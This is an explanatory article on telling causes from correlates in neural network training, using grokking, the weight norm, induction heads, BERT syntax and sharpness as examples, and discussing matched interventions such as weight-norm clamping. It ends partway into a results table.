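# Telling what drives a change in neural network training from what merely accompanies it: matched interventions and the statistics they need

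## Causes, correlates and proximate drivers in a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them until the function does its task well. During training, researchers can record many quantities, such as the size of the network's parameters and outputs, the geometry of its internal representations, and its accuracy on familiar and new data. Many of these quantities change together, so one that shifts just before the network starts to behave differently may not be the cause. To test whether it is, researchers can change that quantity, hold another fixed, and compare the training runs.

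### How a network trains

Most parameters are weights, numbers that multiply the signals passing through the network. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. At each step an algorithm called the optimizer computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets how far. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step whatever the data. In the simplest case one step is

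θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and λ for the strength of the decay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, use this rule with a noise term added, and note that the common optimizer AdamW treats decay the same way. (AdamW also averages recent gradients and rescales them separately for each weight.) With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, decay alone takes 0.1% off every weight per step. If the gradient were zero, the weights would halve in about 690 steps. The usual measure of their overall size is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

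A network that chooses among several answers produces one raw number, a logit, for each. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss on an example is −log p for the correct answer. If there are two possible answers and the correct one has logit 2 against 0 for the other, its probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Multiplying both logits by five raises the probability to 0.99995 and lowers the loss to 0.00005, although the network still gives the same answer. So a network that already gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss just by enlarging its logits. Once the probabilities of the correct answers are very close to 1, the softmax has saturated and the gradient is almost zero.

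Larger weights usually mean larger logits. Layer normalization, which many architectures use to rescale internal signals to a standard size, breaks that link for the weights before it. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes layer normalization as decoupling the scale of the weights from the function the network computes.

Training also involves chance in the initial weights, the choice of training examples and sometimes their order. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Two training runs with identical settings but different seeds can reach the same accuracy at very different times.

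### Grokking and the weight norm

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become near perfect. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks, of which modular addition has become the standard one. Given a and b, the network must output the remainder of a + b on division by a fixed number p. With p = 97, the answer to 60 + 50 is 13. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained a small transformer on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Such a network memorizes its training pairs within a few hundred passes over the data, while its test accuracy stays near chance. In Howe's ten ordinary runs, the median time to reach 95% test accuracy was 19,950 passes, and the fastest run took 5,500. The task suits causal experiments because runs take little compute and it is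 known what the network ends up learning. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a trained network does the sum by representing numbers as waves and combining them with trigonometric identities.

An influential explanation of the delay came from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*. For each value of the weight norm, they found the weights with the lowest training loss at that norm and recorded the test loss as well. Plotted against the norm, training loss has the shape of an L, high at small norms and flat near zero beyond some point. Test loss has the shape of a U, with its minimum near a norm w_c. A network above w_c therefore fits its training data quickly and then has almost no gradient to follow. Only weight decay still moves it, slowly, toward the norm at which solutions generalize. If decay of strength γ acts alone, the norm follows w(t) ≈ w₀ exp(−γt) and reaches w_c after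 a time

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

so that halving the decay doubles the wait. Liu and colleagues called the mismatch between the two loss curves the cause of grokking.

Their evidence on modular addition came from both interventions and observation. They varied weight decay and found the predicted inverse relation between it and the delay over roughly two orders of magnitude, which is good evidence that weight decay affects the delay. They also observed the norm peak during memorization and then fall below its starting value as the network generalized, but other quantities were changing at the same time. When they started a network at 0.8 times the usual norm and held it there, training and test accuracy rose almost together. This was an intervention on the norm itself, though it combined a smaller starting norm with keeping the norm fixed afterwards.

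### Why correlation is cheap

Over long stretches of a run, most internal quantities keep rising or keep falling. Training loss falls, logits grow, and the learning rate often declines on a preset schedule. Any two series that trend will correlate, even if they are unrelated.

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the ordinary test, which assumes independent observations, the odds against getting a correlation that far from zero by chance are many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was meaningless. He was also dissatisfied with the usual explanation that both series depend on time, writing that "I cannot regard time *per se* as a causal factor". The test was misleading because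 the 46 successive points on each slowly falling curve are far from independent.

To show how badly the test can fail, he took two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation over a full cycle is exactly zero. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to +1 or −1, depending on where the stretch falls, and values near zero are the least common. A similar effect may explain a result in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026). In one run, the correlation between a spectral measure of the training path and the loss on held-out data, computed in windows of seven steps, was about −0.95 late in pretraining, +0.83 after a change of data and −0.75 once overfitting set in. The paper attributes the reversals to different phases of learning, which could be right, but two unrelated smooth curves would also produce large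 correlations of changing sign in windows that short.

Recording more points does not prevent spurious correlations. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, studied pairs of independent series in which each value is the previous one plus a random increment. The standard deviation of Spearman's rank correlation between them stays at about 0.47 however long the series are. With 2,000 points, the conventional test at the 5% level treats any correlation above 0.044 in absolute value as significant, so it rejects independence for most unrelated pairs. The probability of a false rejection tends to one as the series lengthen. This happens even though the walks have no built-in trend, unlike a decaying learning rate.

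Subtracting the trend is a partial remedy, and the result depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, followed 90 runs in which already trained language models learned a new task. They correlated the gap between training and validation accuracy with a measure of how differently individual examples pull on the weights. The mean correlation within a run was 0.84. It fell to 0.77 after removing a straight-line trend from both series, 0.47 after removing a quadratic trend and 0.44 after removing a logarithmic one. Shared trends of these simple kinds account for a good part of the original correlation but probably not all of it, since the association stayed positive in 79 of the 90 runs even after logarithmic detrending.

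Sometimes the common driver is easy to identify. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) proposes a score for how strongly training responds to small disturbances. Across ten saved states of one run, the score correlated at 0.64 with the separation that disturbances produced. The learning rate and the size of the updates each correlated with that separation at 0.98. After controlling for both, the score's correlation was 0.69, but with so few points the p-value was 0.057. The score may carry information beyond those two quantities, but ten states from one run are too few to settle it.

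### Coming first is not causing

An effect cannot precede its cause, so order in time can rule out a candidate cause but cannot confirm one. For example, a barometer falls before a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracked spectral entropy, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when a network's internal representations vary evenly in all directions and low when a few directions dominate. In all ten runs, entropy fell below about 0.61 before the network generalized, on average 1,020 steps earlier. The fall might cause generalization. Equally, both might be effects of the network building its arithmetic circuit, with entropy falling early in that process and test accuracy rising late.

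Early signs of generalization are easy to find in grokking, because accuracy rises only when an answer flips from wrong to right. Nanda and colleagues found measures of the growing circuit that improve smoothly throughout the apparent plateau. How far an early sign precedes generalization also depends on the accuracy threshold used to define generalization. The entropy study used 99% test accuracy, which is near the top of the jump, so a lower threshold would have shortened its lead of 1,020 steps.

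### A causal graph for the grokking delay

A causal graph makes the rival explanations explicit. Each arrow means that changing the first quantity would change the second, with the other quantities on the graph held fixed. For the weight norm a small graph is enough:

```
weight decay → weight norm → logit scale → grokking time
weight decay → grokking time
```

Along the upper path, stronger decay makes the weights smaller, which makes the logits smaller, so the softmax saturates less and the network generalizes sooner. The lower arrow covers anything else weight decay might do, such as erasing memorized detail that the training loss no longer sustains. Experiments have to establish whether each arrow represents a real effect.

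Weight decay is a confounder of the weight norm and the grokking time on this graph: a common cause that makes them correlate over and above any effect of one on the other. A linear model shows by how much. Let D be the weight decay, N the norm and T the grokking time, with the logit scale left out for the moment, and suppose

N = −aD + u  and  T = cN − bD + v

where a and b are positive and u and v are independent noise from the seeds. The true effect of the norm is c. Someone who gathers runs with different weight decays and fits a line of T against N will find the slope

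c + ab · Var(D) / Var(N).

The second term comes entirely from weight decay, so the slope is positive even if c is zero. Comparing only runs with the same weight decay removes that term, but it doesn't remove bias from a confounder that nobody recorded.

An intervention deals with both. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to denote one. P(T | N = n) is the distribution of grokking times among runs that happened to have norm n, while P(T | do(N = n)) is the distribution that would result if someone set the norm to n in every run. Setting the norm removes the arrow from weight decay to the norm, and the slope in the linear model becomes c. Weight decay is easy to set because the experimenter chooses its value directly. The norm is an outcome of training, so the experimenter has to override it, for instance with a clamp that resets it after every step, and the override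 may disturb other things too.

The logit scale is a mediator on this graph, a quantity through which a cause produces its effect. Holding it fixed removes part of that effect, unlike holding a confounder fixed, which removes a distortion. If the norm acts only through the logits, it will appear to have no influence among runs with equal logit scale, and it would be wrong to conclude that the norm does not matter. Correlations cannot be used to distinguish a mediator from a confounder, because X and Y are independent once M is fixed in both the chain X → M → Y and the fork X ← M → Y.

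A proximate driver is a quantity whose effect on the outcome does not pass through another quantity on the graph, so the same network can have different proximate drivers depending on which quantities the graph includes. If the graph omits the logit scale, the weight norm is a proximate driver of the grokking time. If the logit scale is included, it replaces the weight norm as the proximate driver. If the saturation of the softmax is also included, the logit scale affects the grokking time through that saturation.

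Published claims about which variable is proximate can therefore seem contradictory but be compatible. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) names the logit scale as the proximal mediator of the weight norm's effect under cross-entropy. The entropy study, which has the same first author, calls entropy collapse the proximate signal. The first paper compared the logit scale with the weight norm, and the second compared entropy with the weight norm, but neither compared entropy with the logit scale. The causal links also depend on the architecture. Howe deliberately left layer normalization out of the network because, with it, a change in the weight norm may not affect the logits.

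### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"X drives Y" can mean several things, and different evidence counts against each.

| Claim | Meaning | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| X predicts Y | Knowing X improves a forecast of Y | Forecasts for new runs are no better with X |
| X affects Y | Setting X to different values changes Y, at least on average | Y has the same distribution whatever value the experimenter sets |
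| X is necessary for Y | Y never happens without X | One case of Y without X |
| X is sufficient for Y | Y always follows X | One case of X without Y |

Truong and colleagues make claims of every type in their entropy study. They forecast the remaining time to grokking from the current entropy, with a curve that explains 54% of the variance. They also intervene to keep the entropy high and conclude that its collapse is the primary driver, although they disclaim a fully causal relationship in Pearl's sense. They claim sufficiency when they describe a threshold below which grokking "invariably follows", but they then report that simpler networks without attention went through the same collapse and never grokked. They conclude that collapse is necessary but not sufficient in their setting. The claim of necessity rests on ten runs out of ten, a result that their 95% interval shows is compatible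 with a true rate as low as 69%.

A proof can support necessity more strongly, within its assumptions. The delay-law paper by Truong and colleagues contains a theorem that no delay can arise unless the memorizing solution has a larger norm than the generalizing one. On a different task, sparse parity, the memorizing solution had the smaller norm, and none of 15 runs showed a delay, as the theorem requires. But the theorem assumes weight decay and a network that is close to linear near its solution. It also compares the norms of two solutions, so on its own it does not establish how fixing the norm at a chosen value would affect the delay.

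A factor can affect an outcome without being necessary for it. For example, weight decay affects how long a network takes to grok, but Golechha reported grokking without it, so it is not necessary in every case.

### The dispute over the norm

Truong, Doan and colleagues divide the work since *Omnigrok* into two camps. Some studies found that networks grok within a narrow range of weight norms. Others argued that the norm is a correlate or the wrong variable. Golechha saw it grow during grokking on image and text data, and Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank solutions. Lyle and colleagues pointed instead to the effective learning rate, which depends on the size of the updates relative to the weights. In 2026 the debate shifted to interventions. Truong, Doan and colleagues clamp the norm at chosen values throughout training. Truong keeps the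 clamp and divides the logits by a constant, which changes their scale but not the norm. The entropy study disturbs the representations while matching the norm to that of undisturbed runs. Howe adds a training signal that favours particular representations, then imposes the resulting norm on runs without the signal. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combines the norm of one run with the weight direction of another and continues training the hybrid. Each method fixes some quantities and lets others vary, and those others can produce an effect that the experimenter attributes to the norm.

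## Ways of changing one quantity during training, and what else they change

An ideal experiment would change one internal quantity of a network and affect the outcome only through that quantity. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the usual definition, which comes from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on a quantity X with respect to an outcome Y overrides every other cause of X, affects Y only through X, if at all, and is statistically independent of the causes of Y that act by routes bypassing X. Independence is easy to arrange in training runs because an experimenter can give every arm the same seeds, but the other two conditions are harder to meet.

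There are three common ways to change an internal quantity during training, and each has its own weak points.

| Method | What the experimenter sets | What stays free | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a computation | Its value at every step | All the weights outside the fixed part | The fixed part can no longer do its other jobs, and the rest of the network trains on unusual inputs |
| Adding a penalty or reward | The strength of an extra term in the loss | The quantity itself, which settles where the extra term and the original loss balance | The extra gradient changes many weights, along with everything else they do |
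| Changing a hyperparameter, such as the learning rate | One setting of the training procedure | The quantity and nearly everything else in the network | Every effect of the setting that does not pass through the quantity |

### Fixing part of a circuit

An induction head helps a transformer continue a repeated pattern. If 0 followed A earlier in a sequence, the head predicts 0 when A appears again. This takes two attention heads, which are units that move information between positions. A head in the first layer adds a record of the previous item to each position, so the position of the 0 also holds a record of the A. The induction head, in the next layer, finds the position whose record matches the current item and copies the 0 from there to the output.

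Induction heads tend to form during a sudden drop in the loss. To find out which parts of the circuit produce this drop, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024) trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third to classify. They reassigned the labels for each sequence, so the network had to read the answer from the context. During a long plateau the network guessed between the two labels in the sequence, and then its accuracy jumped to 99.99%.

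Their hypothesis comes from a toy model in which three vectors a, b and c have to reproduce a target product:

L = ½ Σᵢⱼₖ (aᵢ\* bⱼ\* cₖ\* − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

where the stars mark the target values. The mechanism is easiest to see with single numbers and a target of 1. The loss is then ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent moves a at the rate (1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. Each number learns slowly because the other two are small. As they grow they speed each other up, and the loss falls abruptly after a long wait. With c fixed at 1 from the start, the initial rate is about 0.1, which shortens the plateau without removing it. With b and c both fixed at 1, the rate is simply 1 − a. It starts at 0.9, and the loss decays exponentially with no plateau at all. A plateau is therefore a sign that at least two unfinished parts are waiting for each other.

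Singh and colleagues applied this test to the real network by clamping parts of the circuit to their finished behaviour throughout training. Without a clamp, the drop lasted about 200,000 iterations. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous item made little difference. Supplying all of the first layer's work shortened the drop to about 75,000 iterations, and supplying the copying step instead shortened it to about 50,000. The plateau disappeared when they supplied the entire matching operation, leaving only copying to learn, and largely disappeared when they supplied the first layer and copying together. They concluded that three interacting parts produce the drop: the first layer, the matching step in the second layer, and the copying step, which earlier work had mostly treated as easy.

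Varying the data supported this division. More image classes slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching. The evidence that matching has no interacting parts of its own is weaker, since the loss curve in that case was only closer to an exponential than the other curves were.

Observing an ordinary run would not have revealed the same structure. A common method takes saved states of the network, replaces some parts with perfect versions and measures the loss. Replacing parts afterwards changes the measured loss but not how the network learned. In the toy model, this method shows a sudden improvement in *a*, even though *a* learns smoothly on its own, because *a*'s learning was held up during the run until *b* and *c* were learned.

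Singh and colleagues report several side effects of their clamps. They first tried copying the first-layer weights from a fully trained network. Learning was much faster if that network had started from the same seed as the new one, although every copied layer worked perfectly. The second layer has to learn which part of the network's internal signal carries the information, and networks with different seeds store it in different places. They therefore fixed activations, the signals that pass through the network, instead of weights. Even so, their first-layer clamp made the task slightly easier, because it kept apart two kinds of information that an ordinary network adds together. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous item slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. Someone who tried only that clamp might have concluded that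 attention to the previous item is harmful.

The timing of the intervention also matters. Removing any one second-layer head after training reduced accuracy by at most about 1%, because the other heads compensated. Training with only one such head from the start also led to near-perfect performance, but the drop came later, so the additional heads affect when the drop happens but aren't necessary for the final performance.

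### Penalizing or rewarding a quantity

Many quantities have no known final value to impose, but an experimenter can still push them up or down by adding a term to the loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialize in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure. In ordinary training it appeared abruptly, between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and soon afterwards the model began to handle difficult grammar correctly.

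The order fits a causal story, but a comparison between finished models does not. Across 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the strength of the structure and either grammatical ability or loss. (The R² values they give, −2,821 and −317, are impossible for a least-squares line fitted to the same points, so they do not measure how weak the correlation is.)

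Their intervention changed the loss to

L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight that any head places between the two words, added over both directions. A positive λ penalizes the structure and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, with three seeds per arm, the results were as follows. The ranges are standard errors.

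| Arm | Loss (lower is better) | Language tasks (GLUE) | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Structure rewarded | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Structure penalized | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

BLiMP measures how often a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The penalty prevented the abrupt rise in grammatical ability and lowered the final score by 0.07, about twice the standard error of that difference. This is evidence that the structure affects grammatical ability. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the structure is necessary, because the penalized models still scored well above chance. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the model eventually finds other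 ways to represent some of the same abilities.

Rewarding the structure did not improve the grammar score. One explanation is that the structure may have to reach a threshold, beyond which more of it makes no difference. Chen and colleagues suggest this because, in the rewarded models, grammatical ability emerged before the structure had stopped growing. A threshold would also explain the lack of correlation across the 25 ordinary models, if all of them had passed it.

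The loss column shows why a penalty is hard to interpret. Penalizing and rewarding the structure both raised the loss, and rewarding it raised the loss more. Some of the increase probably comes from forcing attention into an unnatural pattern, regardless of how that pattern relates to syntax. Grammatically linked words also tend to be close together, and in the penalized models the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. The penalty may therefore have removed a preference for nearby words as well as the preference for grammatically linked ones. Penalizing attention between unlinked words at the same distances would help to separate the two effects.

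Chen and colleagues warn that their intervention may also affect a factor entangled with the structure, and they limit their conclusion to the structure or something closely associated with it. They defend the intervention on the grounds that its penalty targets attention between specific words. They also found that grammatical ability always emerged after the structure, even when they shifted the structure's timing. That order is hard to reconcile with two unrelated developments, but a third factor that moved with the structure would also produce it. One candidate is the norm of the classifier's weights, which the penalty did not constrain. In ordinary runs, this norm began to rise faster just as grammatical ability appeared.

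The schedule is also part of the intervention. Lifting the penalty at about 6,000 steps, during the penalized model's own drop in loss, produced the worst models, while keeping it on for longer permanently prevented the structure from rising abruptly. The small advantage of lifting it at 3,000 steps deserves some caution, because Chen and colleagues chose that setting for having the lowest loss at 100,000 steps among those they tried, and its advantages were no longer significant in longer runs.

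### Moving sharpness without moving generalization

Changing a hyperparameter affects so many properties of a network that a change in the outcome is weak evidence that any particular one of them caused it. A result where the suspected cause changes but the outcome does not can be more informative.

The main example is sharpness, which describes how narrow the valley of the loss is around the weights at the end of training. A common measure is λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. λ_max is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Many researchers have thought that flat solutions generalize better because the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and in a broad valley a small shift raises the loss only slightly.

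In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023) lowered λ_max in four ways. They trained image classifiers until each reached 99% training accuracy, with three to five seeds for most settings.

- Raising the learning rate lowered λ_max at every batch size, a batch being the set of examples used for one update. Test accuracy rose with batches of 100 images but levelled off with batches of 5,000.
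- Raising the learning rate and the batch size in proportion lowered λ_max and left test accuracy about the same.
- Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is a training method that favours flat solutions. Making it stronger lowered λ_max throughout, but accuracy improved only with small batches and fell slightly with large ones.
- Dropout switches off random units during training. Accuracy improved up to a dropout rate of about 0.2. At a rate of 0.7 it was lower than at 0.1, although λ_max was lower as well.

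In the large-batch runs, the learning rate η controls λ_max almost directly. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ exceeds 2, the distance grows, so training cannot settle where λ_max is above 2/η. In practice λ_max stays near that limit, and a learning rate ten times higher gives a solution about ten times flatter. Past a certain point, further flattening did not improve accuracy.

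These results rule out the simplest version of the sharpness explanation, in which the learning rate improves generalization only by lowering λ_max. If that were true, accuracy would respond the same way whenever λ_max fell. Small-batch and large-batch runs with similar values of λ_max also differed in accuracy. Batch normalization, which rescales internal signals using statistics of the current batch, barely changed λ_max but raised accuracy at large learning rates and lowered it at small ones.

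But an unchanged outcome does not prove that sharpness has no effect. Suppose a hyperparameter changes sharpness by ΔS and test accuracy by

ΔY = c ΔS + d

where c is the effect of sharpness and d is everything else the hyperparameter does. If ΔY is close to zero, then d is close to −c ΔS, which is compatible with a sizeable c. Heavy dropout plausibly has costs of its own that could hide a benefit of flatness. Cancellation is a less convincing explanation when learning rate and batch size rise together, because it would have to hold at one setting after another. Flatness might also help only in the presence of small-batch noise. And Kaur and colleagues found an exception in networks with batch normalization, where stronger SAM improved accuracy with large batches as well, though they ran this test with a single seed. They limit their conclusion to λ_max and leave other measures of flatness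 open.

Later work has tried many of those measures. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) used adaptive sharpness, which scales each disturbance to the size of the weight it disturbs. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet images, adaptive sharpness had a near-zero or negative correlation with test error. Across the paper's experiments, sharpness tended to vary with training settings such as the learning rate, and those settings helped generalization in some setups and hurt it in others. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), training on altered copies of the images raised a classifier's test accuracy by more than 15% while two measures of sharpness grew about a hundredfold.

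Other results are more favourable to sharpness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization across varied training recipes. Those recipes differ in learning rate, weight decay and data, any of which could drive both quantities. Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, found that learning rates beyond the stability limit led to flatter solutions and better generalization, but the rotation of the Hessian's eigenvectors was sometimes a better predictor than sharpness. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested sixteen pairings of a sharpness measure with a complexity measure. Suitable pairs explained generalization well in many settings and failed in others. A two-factor account would fit the mixed results for sharpness alone, but it rests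 on Pareto analysis and regression, which do not establish how generalization would change if sharpness changed while complexity stayed fixed.

### When one target value allows several interventions

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it changes several variables at once, and soft if it influences a variable without overriding its other causes. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be both, and that there are no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from them. He adds that researchers can realistically hold confounders fixed only for groups of people. The syntactic penalty was also soft, and probably fat-handed. Researchers who train networks have an advantage over psychologists because they can start two training runs from identical weights and record any quantity in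 both, so they can detect the side effects they think to measure.

Even with a perfect record, the effect of setting a quantity to a given value can depend on how it is set. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such a manipulation ambiguous. In their invented example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers know only about the total, which is medium if one kind is high and the other low. A diet that produces a medium total through high LDL and low HDL gives a probability of heart disease of 0.8, while one that produces it through low LDL and high HDL gives 0.1. With their assumed frequencies, the rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium can raise or lower the risk, depending on the diet.

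A randomized trial would not reveal this ambiguity, because it would estimate the effect of only the diet the researchers used and would not show that another diet would have had a different effect. Adding patients would make the estimate more precise, but it would still apply only to that diet. Likewise, adding seeds to a training experiment makes the estimate more precise only for the intervention that was used.

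Ambiguity does not always matter. If both ways of reaching a medium total cholesterol gave a heart disease risk of 0.3, the effect on heart disease would be determinate, meaning it would be the same whichever way the researchers used. The effect on a disease that depends on HDL alone would still be indeterminate. Dong therefore argues that whether an intervention is well defined depends on the effect of interest, and that a variable can be a good choice of cause for one outcome and a poor one for another.

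### The weight norm as a sum of parts

Like total cholesterol, the total weight norm can change by the same amount in different ways, with different effects. It is the square root of the sum of the squared layer norms, so many combinations of layer norms give the same total. Consider a network without biases that has two layers of weights, each of norm 1, with a ReLU between them that sets negative signals to zero. Its total norm is about 1.41. Doubling the first layer and halving the second raises the total to 2.06 but leaves the network's output the same for every input. Multiplying both layers by 1.46 also raises the total to 2.06, but it makes the logits 2.1 times larger, which brings the softmax closer to saturation under cross-entropy.

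Rescaling can affect later training even if it doesn't change the outputs. In the example with one layer doubled and the other halved, the first layer's gradient halves and the second's doubles, so the layers change at different speeds under plain gradient descent. Rescaling weights that feed into layer normalization can also affect later training without changing the outputs. AdamW's steps do not grow with the weights, so enlarging the weights makes their direction change more slowly, which in effect lowers their learning rate.

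Woodward proposes that variables on a causal graph should be independently fixable, meaning that each can be set to any of its values whatever values the others have. This requirement helps in deciding which quantities to treat as separate causes. Total cholesterol, LDL and HDL together fail it because any two determine the third. The weights and the weight norm also fail, because fixing all the weights fixes the norm. The norm and the direction of the weight vector pass. Any nonzero weight vector can be written as θ = ru, where r is the norm and u has length 1, and an experimenter can combine any r with any u.

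*Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) deals with variables that depend on others non-causally, as the norm depends on the weights. Every change to the norm is a change to the weights, so a strict reading of the conditions for an ideal intervention would rule out any experiment on the norm. Woodward therefore stops counting the underlying variables as a separate route to the outcome. This makes experiments on the norm possible, but it also admits changes to the weights that affect grokking for reasons unrelated to the norm. The experimenter still has to check whether the effect is determinate, meaning that a given change to the norm has the same effect however the weights are changed to produce it.

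Two quantities that both depend on the weights may also fail to be independently fixable. Suppose a network with two weights has to learn the product θ₁θ₂ = 1, with loss ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)². At every solution, the sharpness λ_max equals the squared weight norm, θ₁² + θ₂². Both are 2 at the solution (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Changing the sharpness of a solution therefore always changes its norm, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two drives differences in an outcome between solutions.

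With cross-entropy the relationship can reverse. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights raises the norm and flattens the loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that even adaptive sharpness then shrinks toward zero, so they normalize the logits before measuring sharpness. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) observes that simple rescalings which lower sharpness often raise the parameter norm, so it treats the two jointly. An experiment that changes one therefore needs to record the other.

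*The Problem of Variable Choice* (Woodward, 2015) points out that causal conclusions can depend on which variables a researcher selects, so it is worth testing whether the total weight norm is a suitable variable for explaining grokking. Researchers can raise the norm by starting with larger weights, weakening weight decay, enlarging a single layer or adding noise in random directions. If several of these methods produce the same norm and the same grokking time, the norm's effect on grokking time doesn't depend on which of them is used. If the times differ at the same norm, the norms of individual layers or the logit scale may be better variables. Clamping the norm by multiplying all the weights by a common factor after every step is only one way to change it, so the results apply to other methods only if those methods give the same grokking time.

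## Clamping the weight norm to see whether it sets the time of generalization

When networks train freely with weight decay, they tend to grok at nearly the same weight norm. Truong and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59, and its norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of pairs used for training rose from 30% to 65%. With stronger weight decay, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time sevenfold but left the norm at about 49. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found a looser cluster of norms across five models, with one seed each. They took this as evidence that grokking happens when the norm falls to a threshold.

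The norm could instead affect how fast a general solution forms, without having to reach any particular value. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) followed 14 runs and found that the norm at memorization did not predict the grokking time (rank correlation 0.06), but that networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. A threshold and an effect on speed would both fit that pattern, and so would a third explanation, in which weight decay shrinks the norm and separately speeds up grokking. Holding the norm fixed above the proposed threshold helps to tell these explanations apart, because the network should never generalize if the threshold is real, but should generalize late if a high norm only slows it down.

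### The clamp as an algorithm

Truong and colleagues hold the norm with a clamp that works as follows.

1. Train free control runs and record w_c, the norm at which they grok.
2. Start a new run from the same seed. From a chosen step onward, take each AdamW step as usual.
3. After the step, compute the total norm ‖W‖ = √(‖E‖² + ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), where E is the table that turns each input number into a vector and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers.
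4. Multiply all three matrices by ρw_c / ‖W‖, so that the norm becomes exactly ρ times w_c.
5. Leave AdamW's moments, its running averages of past gradients and their squares, as they are, and return to step 2.

With w_c = 54.6 and ρ = 1.15, the target is 62.8. If a step takes the norm to 63.0, the clamp multiplies every weight by 0.997. Neither the clamp nor weight decay applies to biases, the constants that each layer adds to its signals.

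Truong and colleagues start the clamp after memorization and before grokking. In the follow-up study, Truong starts it at step 500 and describes this as before memorization, but the study's tables show memorization at 175 to 250 steps. So in both studies, the clamp mainly affects the delay between memorization and generalization.

The clamp also nearly cancels weight decay. If u is the part of AdamW's step that comes from the gradient, one step gives

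W′ = (1 − ηλ)W − ηu = (1 − ηλ) [W − ηu / (1 − ηλ)].

The clamp resets the overall size of the weights, so the factor in front of the bracket has no effect. The update is then equivalent to a step without decay at a learning rate of η / (1 − ηλ), which is 0.1% higher than η when ηλ = 0.001. Clamped arms therefore differ in their norm but hardly at all in the direct effect of weight decay. However, the clamp can have some of the same effect as decay, because it shrinks all the weights, including any that only store memorized detail, whenever gradient steps increase the norm. The amount of shrinkage may differ between arms.

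### How the delay grows with the norm

The main experiment tested every combination of four norms and four learning rates, with 16 seeds per combination and a limit of 30,000 steps. All arms started from the same initial weights and data split, and arms that differed only in the held norm also shared their training until the clamp began. The median grokking times, in steps, were as follows.

| Held norm | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
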